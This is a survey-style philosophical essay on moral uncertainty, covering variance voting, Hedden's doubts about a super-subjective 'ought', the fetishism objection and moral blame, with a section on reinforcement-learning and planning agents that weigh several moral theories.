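The Borda rule handles absolutism better than MITE does, since a forbidden act comes last and a theory with little credence has little influence. But the rule gives a one-place drop to murder no more weight than any other one-place drop. It also fails to handle options theories. In Hedden's charity example, giving online beats giving by post and ties with saving, so it earns a point, while saving earns none. Someone certain of the theory would again not be permitted to save.

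A paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit research group, proposes dividing resources among the theories instead. Its example is a donor with 0.6 credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 0.4 in one that favors helping future generations. Suppose that on each theory a dollar does five times as much good when spent on the favored cause. Under MEC, the donor would give everything to global health, but the paper's Property Rights Theory supports a 60/40 split. Splitting is attractive for money, but it is less clear how to divide a decision such as whether to have an abortion. The paper also extends the theory to indivisible choices.

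### Equalizing the spread

Some theories specify how much better one act is than another, but share no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for these theories, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (a standard measure of spread) and then applies MEC.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average of raw scores | Average after equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
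| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 900 | 454.5 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | −0.30 |

C wins on the raw scores only because the second theory's scores are 100 times as spread out, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 450, against 4.5 for the first theory. Subtracting each theory's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns the first theory's scores of 10, 9 and 0 into 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41, and the second theory's into −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82. B, which is nearly the best act on both theories, now wins.

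MacAskill and colleagues defend equalizing variance by arguing that equally credible theories should have equal influence on the decision. A theory that scores every act the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. Equalizing those distances is equivalent to equalizing variance. Lockhart's equal-stakes principle equalizes only the best and worst scores, which gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every act at one extreme or the other.

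The main difficulty is deciding which acts to include when measuring the spread. If the agent includes only the two acts she is choosing between, the gap between them becomes the same size on both theories, and the theory with more credence determines her choice whatever the stakes. If she includes more acts, the result can depend on acts she would never choose.

### Moral uncertainty in artificial agents

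Both effects matter in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by the AI researchers Ecoffet and Lehman (2021). Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If moral theories shared a scale, the reward could be the credence-weighted sum of their scores. Ecoffet and Lehman looked for methods that would work without a shared scale.

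They trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. They varied X and the agent's credences in two theories. The utilitarian scores counted every harm, while the deontological (duty-based) scores counted only harms the agent caused.

In their first method, Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory. Every learner gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the program weights the votes by credence. When there was only one decision, each learner spent its whole budget on its favored action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When agents faced two trolley problems in a row, the learners could save votes for the second, which made the results somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

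Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In a second test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it into two people or do nothing. These options scored −1, −2 and −X on utilitarianism and −4, −1 and 0 on deontology. Apart from minor glitches, agents trained with Nash voting always pushed the man or did nothing.

Variance voting fixed both flaws. With 10 people on the track and equal credences, equalizing the spread within this one choice gives diverting a score of 0.49 and both other options scores below zero. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents also became more inclined to divert as X rose. This was possible because the researchers averaged each theory's variance over the situations an agent might meet, which let choices with more lives at stake count for more.

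The method failed when they added a "doomsday" button, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. No agent ever pressed it, but its presence often changed the outcome from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones. With X = 10 and one bystander, diverting is 9 points better than doing nothing on utilitarianism, while doing nothing is 1 point better on deontology. Once the button is included, the 9-point difference is only 0.06 of a standard deviation, while the 1-point difference is 0.22.

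The button did not affect Nash voting. Deleting it would have solved the problem here, since both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to extend this fix to harder cases. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which implies that any deterministic voting system must sometimes violate a unanimous preference or respond to irrelevant options, unless one voter dictates the result. Their main experiments covered only theories that satisfy the standard axioms. Even their deontological theory gave pushing the man a finite score, so these experiments did not test an absolute prohibition.

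In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tried a method that does not need numerical scores from every theory. The people responsible for a system rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed, instead of assigning credences. A planning program then evaluates each act in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against an act if it violates a theory that some other act's outcome does not violate, and if the act being evaluated also carried the greater risk of that violation. The program looks for the plan with the lowest probability of such outcomes.

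The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from a neighbor, who might need it herself. If each death scores −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5. Waiting two hours for a delivery gives Hal an 84% chance of dying, for an expected utility of −8.4. The program can compare these utilities and check whether each act breaks a duty, without converting duties into utilities. It can therefore include a strict prohibition without assigning an infinite negative utility to breaking it. However, a ranking of theories doesn't show whether someone is 51% or 99% confident in her preferred theory.

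Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, keep credences but let them vary with the circumstances and the act. They present a formal model, not a working system, and illustrate it with a small firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that might save dozens of people later. Because the robot cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last, the model gives utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the attempt to save the insulin.

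This adjustment can lead MEC to choose an act that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores acts A and B as 10 and 9, and another scores them as 2 and 1. If both theories have weight 0.5 for B, its weighted score is 5. If the first theory has weight 0.1 for A and the second has 0.9, A's weighted score is 2.8. Szabo and Modgil argue that such results need not be a mistake, and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds in each of them. Their model does not replace a common scale, since it takes the theories' numerical scores as given.

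Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that most designers of reinforcement-learning agents leave out moral philosophy altogether. These designers typically add moral good and evil to the reward function as further goals, or rely on human feedback without asking whether it is suitable. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that good and bad come in degrees, whereas right and wrong do not. A reward is a number, so a designer who adds a prohibition to a reward function must choose the size of the penalty for breaking it, and a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

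## Should moral uncertainty affect what one ought to do at all?

Even if someone found a rule that could handle every moral theory, Hedden would still ask what purpose it served. He sees three ways to respond to the failure of MITE. Philosophers could keep looking for a better formula, but he thinks the problems are too deep for technical repairs. They could say that there are facts about what a morally uncertain person ought to do, but that no theory can state them. Hedden admits that he has no compelling argument against this. He prefers to explore a third, more radical response, that the super-subjective "ought" serves no clear purpose and philosophers can do without it.

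Hedden starts from the reasons for having a subjective "ought" as well as an objective one. A subjective "ought" depends on your beliefs, so it is supposed to be accessible to you, to guide your choices and to fit better with praise and blame. In the pill case, you can't know that the bottle contains rat poison, so advice that depends on that fact can't help you decide. If your friend takes the pills and dies, you are not to blame, because you had good reason to think they were painkillers. Hedden tentatively suggests that none of these reasons carries over to moral uncertainty.

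### Are moral truths already within reach?

Hedden thinks that fundamental moral truths, unlike facts about what is in a bottle, may be a priori, meaning that people can know them by reflection alone. If so, nothing in principle prevents people from learning them, and a person's evidence entails them, whatever that evidence is. He finds this view of ethics plausible but doesn't argue for it, and he grants that a priori truths need not be obvious.

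Mathematics provides a test. The thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9, and anyone could in principle work this out by reflection. A person who hasn't worked it out, and has no time to, might give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. Suppose she can take a bet that wins her $10 if the digit is 9 and costs her $100 if it isn't. By her credences, the bet's expected value is 0.1 × $10 − 0.9 × $100, or −$89. She ought to refuse it, in the sense of "ought" that matters when she is deciding, even though the bet would win and her evidence entails that it would.

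Hedden could reply that the digit is a descriptive matter, so doubt about it may affect what she subjectively ought to do. But then the fact that moral truths are knowable a priori doesn't make moral doubt irrelevant, and he needs another reason to treat it differently. He could instead say that she ought to be certain of every a priori truth, and so ought to take the bet. That would be strange advice for someone who can't do the calculation in time. Either way, the argument from access does not seem to work by itself.

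### Guidance and the value of thinking further

Hedden accepts that morally uncertain people want guidance, but he thinks that part of what they need is to deliberate further, and that they already have ordinary reasons to do so. They have epistemic reasons to think about important matters. The true moral theory, whichever it is, will also often recommend deliberation, since people who deliberate reliably are more likely to act as it requires.

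Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, argues that this kind of explanation leaves something out. He compares ethics to research on the health effects of the fatty acid DHA. In one sense, only the researchers with mistaken views ought to do more research, but in another sense they all ought to, because nobody has yet established what the effects are. Sepielli thinks people likewise ought to reflect on hard moral questions just because the answers are uncertain. He is responding to Brian Weatherson, another critic of hedging, but Hedden has a partial answer. A person with credence 0.6 in the true theory might still act against it, so the theory can imply that she ought to reflect, as well as those who reject it.

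MacAskill and colleagues give a case that is harder to explain this way. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee, can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought at length about the value of chimpanzee welfare. They stipulate that she will later forget the episode, so the letter can't improve any other decision. Buying it seems sensible. Yet whichever view of chimpanzees is true, the best course is to give the medicine to the right patient immediately and keep the $5. Hedden could say that the true theory should allow for the chance that Susan will choose wrongly without the letter. But then Susan would be treating her own choice as something to predict, even though she is the one making it.

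In *The Value of Normative Information*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell examines an argument for hedging based on the principle that learning moral truths is useful for making decisions. He finds that this principle is inconsistent with the corresponding principle about empirical truths. Anyone who relies on the letter case therefore has to explain which principle to restrict.

At some point Susan has to stop thinking and treat someone. Hedden says that a person who must act now may "need to simply make a decision". But Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, thinks that if Susan wants to do what she has most reason to do and doesn't know which act that is, she can still make her best try. The rule "follow whichever theory is true" does not identify her best try, because it leaves her as unsure as before. Identifying her best try gives the super-subjective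 "ought" the kind of role that Hedden asked its defenders to specify.

The difficulty is that a morally uncertain person might also be unsure how to handle her uncertainty, then unsure how to handle that second uncertainty, and so on. Sepielli hopes that the different levels will often lead to the same act. Suppose she thinks a theory that recommends act A is slightly more likely than one that recommends act B, but more is at stake on the second theory. She is unsure whether to follow the more likely theory or hedge, but is much more confident in hedging, which favors B. Following the more likely of these two policies also leads to B, and so does hedging between them, provided that about as much is at stake on each. But hedging between the policies requires comparing stakes across views, which Hedden said nobody could do. MacAskill and colleagues point out that human beings can't hold infinitely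 many levels of doubt. That stops the regress without resolving her doubts, so she may not feel that she has received much guidance.

### Is hedging a moral fetish?

Hedden's main objection to wanting this guidance concerns motives. The philosopher Michael Smith distinguished two ways of caring about morality. A person who cares about it *de re* cares about the things that in fact matter, such as honesty and her children's welfare. A person who cares about it *de dicto* wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith called having only *de dicto* concern a fetish.

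Weatherson applied this idea to moral risk in "Running Risks Morally". Sepielli quotes his example of Martha, who thinks that eating meat is probably permissible, as it in fact is in the example, but might be seriously wrong. Weatherson says that if she turns down a steak, it can't be for the cow's sake, because she doesn't value the cow's interests and has no duty to. She must be doing it out of concern for morality as such, and he thinks there is something wrong with that.

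Hedden borrows the fetishism objection but limits it to hedging. He doesn't think it is fetishistic to deliberate further, especially about whether an act would be unfair or disrespectful. He also wants people's motives to respond to their moral beliefs, since otherwise there would be little point in moral debate. He attributes the objection to Elizabeth Harman as well as Weatherson, and suspects that she overstates it. In a later paper, however, *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Harman distinguishes her view from Smith's. She argues that concern for morality can lack value when it is really concern for things that don't matter.

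Sepielli's 2016 article mentions Hedden but focuses on Weatherson's fuller version of the argument. Sepielli first denies that someone who hedges must be thinking about rightness as such. If Martha has some credence that animal suffering matters, the suffering itself can move her to some degree, just as people drive to a shop to buy food even when they aren't sure it is open. She might also be trying to avoid something close to murder, which is a more specific concern than avoiding wrongness.

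This seems right about what moves Martha, but it doesn't settle how strongly she should be moved. Sepielli says the strength also depends on the rule she accepts for handling uncertainty, and Hedden could say that her fetish lies in consulting the rule. But people also consult rules about ordinary risk. A doctor who looks up how to weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits can still be acting for her patient's sake.

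Sepielli also denies that concern for rightness has to be a bad motive. Smith criticized people who care about nothing else, but someone could care directly about her friends when she knows what she owes them and think about rightness only when she doesn't. The alternative in those cases is a leap of faith, which hardly seems more virtuous.

Finally, Sepielli argues that a bad motive for following a rule would not make the rule false, because we don't tell people to avoid an otherwise advisable act just because they would do it for the wrong reason. This is a better reply to Weatherson than to Hedden, who uses the charge of fetishism to argue that a good person would not look for a theory like MITE. If that were true, nobody would need the theory for guidance, even if it were correct.

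MacAskill and colleagues address this point more directly by describing a morally conscientious agent, who cares both about doing right and about what makes acts right. They agree that caring about suffering only because it makes acts wrong would be fetishistic. But they think it would also be a defect to care about suffering without caring at all whether one was acting wrongly. A person who realizes that something she does is wrong should start to care about the features that make it wrong, and concern for rightness can lead her to do so.

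They also describe someone who must choose between two buttons and knows almost nothing about what the buttons do. Pressing the first is right according to both theories she takes seriously, while pressing the second is right according to one and wrong according to the other. She has only rightness and wrongness to go on, and choosing the safe button doesn't seem to be a vice.

Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, accepts that an act deserves moral credit only if the person responds to moral reasons, a theory of praise she thinks lies behind the fetishism objection. She argues that obstacles to acting well can create new reasons. A selfish person who can't quickly change may have reason to avoid situations that bring out her selfishness. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, and a person who can't resolve it may have reason to adopt the best remaining strategy. If she is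 confident that avoiding meat is permissible but unsure whether eating it is, that strategy may be to avoid meat.

The comparison with selfishness is limited, though. The true moral theory can give a selfish person a reason to avoid temptation, because avoiding it will help her act as the theory requires. But if animals don't matter, the true theory gives Martha no such reason to refuse the steak. Hicks must therefore base Martha's reason to hedge on her aim of acting permissibly, as she sees her situation. Someone who already denies that moral doubt affects what one ought to do will probably reject this step. Still, Hicks shows that one can accept the demand to respond to moral reasons without regarding all hedging as fetishistic.

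### Does moral ignorance excuse?

Hedden takes his first doubt about blame from an earlier article by Harman. She described protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Assuming that abortion is permissible and yelling at the women is wrong, she argued that the protesters are blameworthy even if they came to their beliefs responsibly. Hedden finds her position less compelling when the stakes are smaller or the error is less egregious. Vegetarians, for example, don't usually feel much anger at friends who eat meat. He suggests that the friends may still deserve blame, and that people hold back from blaming them because they can imagine acting the same way. He says that he himself is blameworthy for not giving much more of his money to the distant needy.

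Hedden's argument doesn't depend on that, because even if moral ignorance can excuse, there might be no matching "ought". A brutal, abusive upbringing can excuse a man's violence, or at least reduce his blame, but nobody infers that he *ought*, in some special sense, to have been violent.

Harman makes a stronger argument. She holds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they subjectively ought not to have done it. If moral beliefs determined what people subjectively ought to do, then anyone certain of a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman thinks this is clearly false. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances.

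MacAskill and colleagues, whose first chapter mainly answers Weatherson and Harman, agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse someone. They think Susan is excused because she did her best to find out what was right, considering all the empirical and moral evidence available to her, and they would judge her differently if she had formed her views on blind faith. This answers the cruder examples, but Harman has a version of Max who has thought about morality as much as most people, listened to the arguments against his view, and concluded that his critics have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Harman says Max is still to blame, because failing to see why killing is wrong is itself a failure to care enough about it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we can't expect more of someone who has done her best, which is plausible for Susan but much less so for Max.

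Harman also tests the view with the case of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he gives 0.1 credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If breaking the promise is wrong by 1 unit on his usual view, MITE implies that he ought to break it whenever teaching her is wrong by more than 9 units on the conservative view. Harman thinks Bob ought to teach her anyway, and that she could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

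Sepielli avoids this result by using probabilities that don't depend on Bob's confidence. He puts the probability of the conservative view at about zero, so it gives Bob no reason to break his promise. But Bob thinks the view is more likely than that, and the less the relevant probabilities depend on his beliefs, the less he can use them for guidance. Sepielli also questions whether every useful kind of subjective "ought" has to excuse people who follow it.

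Accepting that second reply means conceding much of Hedden's point about blame, but it makes the comparison with a brutal upbringing less important. A violent man's childhood may affect how others should judge him, but it doesn't help him decide whether to hit someone, whereas Susan's doubts about chimpanzees bear on how she might divide the medicine. If there is a good reason for a super-subjective "ought", it is more likely to be guidance than blame.

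### How much does Susan's case assume?

Susan's case is probably the best one for hedging, since splitting the medicine has the highest average value across the two moral views she takes seriously, although neither ranks it first. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if Susan ought to split the medicine, this "ought" must have a different sense from the one in those views. Otherwise, she would have to reject both views as soon as she reached her decision.

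Hedden would object to averaging across the two views, but the result hardly depends on the exact scale. On the second view, both patients' welfare counts equally, and the options score 50, 98 and 100. The table shows the averages after multiplying those scores by different numbers.

| Multiplier for the second view | Treat the human | Split | Treat the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.25 | 24.99 | 0.5 |
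| 1 | 50 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 275 | 514.5 | 500 |
| 50 | 1,275 | 2,474.5 | 2,500 |

Splitting comes first for any multiplier between 1/48 and 24.5. So Susan needs some reason to think that the right exchange rate isn't extreme, but not a precise figure. The two views' agreement about the value of human welfare seems to provide that reason. She also needs to know how large the differences between the options are within each view, because the three options tie under the Borda rule, which uses only rankings.

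Hedden has another way to resist the case. Suppose a reader is certain that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for half as much as a human's. The scores are then 50 for treating the human, 49 + 24.5 = 73.5 for splitting and 50 for treating the chimpanzee, the same as Susan's averages. Splitting is best on any view that gives chimpanzee welfare between about 2% and 96% of the weight of human welfare. Many readers probably hold such a view, so they may approve of splitting because they think it is objectively right, not because Susan is uncertain.

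Harman explains another case in a similar way. A slaveholder is 90% sure that he must beat his slaves and 10% sure that doing so is gravely wrong. He ought not to beat them because beating them is wrong, and his doubts are not needed to explain this. Her explanation works well here. In Susan's case, though, the reader has to keep in mind that one of two extreme views is true, and it is hard to know how well people do this.

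### An act that might be wrong and one that can't be

Dominance cases avoid the problem of scales. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but isn't sure. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't, so it seems she ought to choose it. But if her uncertainty is irrelevant and animals don't matter, she has no reason to prefer the risotto.

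Hedden says that a believer in the super-subjective "ought" might accept a principle like this without having a general theory. He doesn't say how he would explain Jane's case, but his footnote about akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, suggests an answer. In the footnote, a person is certain that A is better than B but does B anyway. She acts wrongly if she is right about A, and if she is wrong, she has a moral belief that she ought not to have. We can therefore explain why she is open to criticism in either case without a super-subjective "ought".

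For Jane, this would mean that ordering the foie gras is wrong if animals matter, and that her doubts are mistaken if they don't. But Jane isn't certain of anything false. To criticize her in the second case, Hedden would have to say she ought to have been certain that animals don't matter, which is a lot to ask on a difficult question. It also fits awkwardly with the first part of his paper, which argues that if any moral uncertainty is reasonable, people can reasonably give some credence to theories that MITE can't handle.

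Jane's case is therefore good evidence that moral doubt sometimes matters, but it supports very little hedging. If she would enjoy the foie gras more, or if the risotto also carried some moral risk, dominance would no longer apply. She would have to weigh one consideration against another, and would again face the problems of comparison.

### Factual doubts that rest on moral doubts

Critics of hedging hold that a person's descriptive beliefs affect what she subjectively ought to do, but her moral beliefs don't. The two are difficult to separate when a descriptive belief depends on a moral one. Harman describes Betsy, who can press a button without knowing what it does. An adviser whose moral views Betsy shares tells her there is a 10% chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy infers that it might kill or seriously injure someone, so she ought not to press it. Harman can accept this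 conclusion because she allows moral beliefs to matter when they support beliefs about the facts.

Harman's example of Arthur is more troubling. A reliable oracle tells him that pressing a green button is morally required. Because Arthur has many false moral views, he concludes that the button does one of several things he approves of, all of which are actually wrong. On Harman's view, he ought not to press it. She admits that this might seem bizarre, but says it may seem less strange if Arthur is also to blame for his moral beliefs.

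Abelard Podgorski argues in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* that existing views on both sides have trouble with cases in which descriptive beliefs depend on moral ones, but that only those who think moral uncertainty matters can fix the problem. In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Pamela Robinson defends the skeptics, who think moral uncertainty doesn't matter. She argues that the existing objections to their view fail, and that there are stronger ones but skeptics can answer those too.

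Hedden might repair his view by using the descriptive beliefs that Arthur would have if he were certain of the true moral theory. Arthur would then infer from the oracle's advice that the button does something good, so he ought to press it. But this "ought" would depend on beliefs that Arthur doesn't have and may have no practical way of reaching, and the subjective "ought" was supposed to avoid that dependence.
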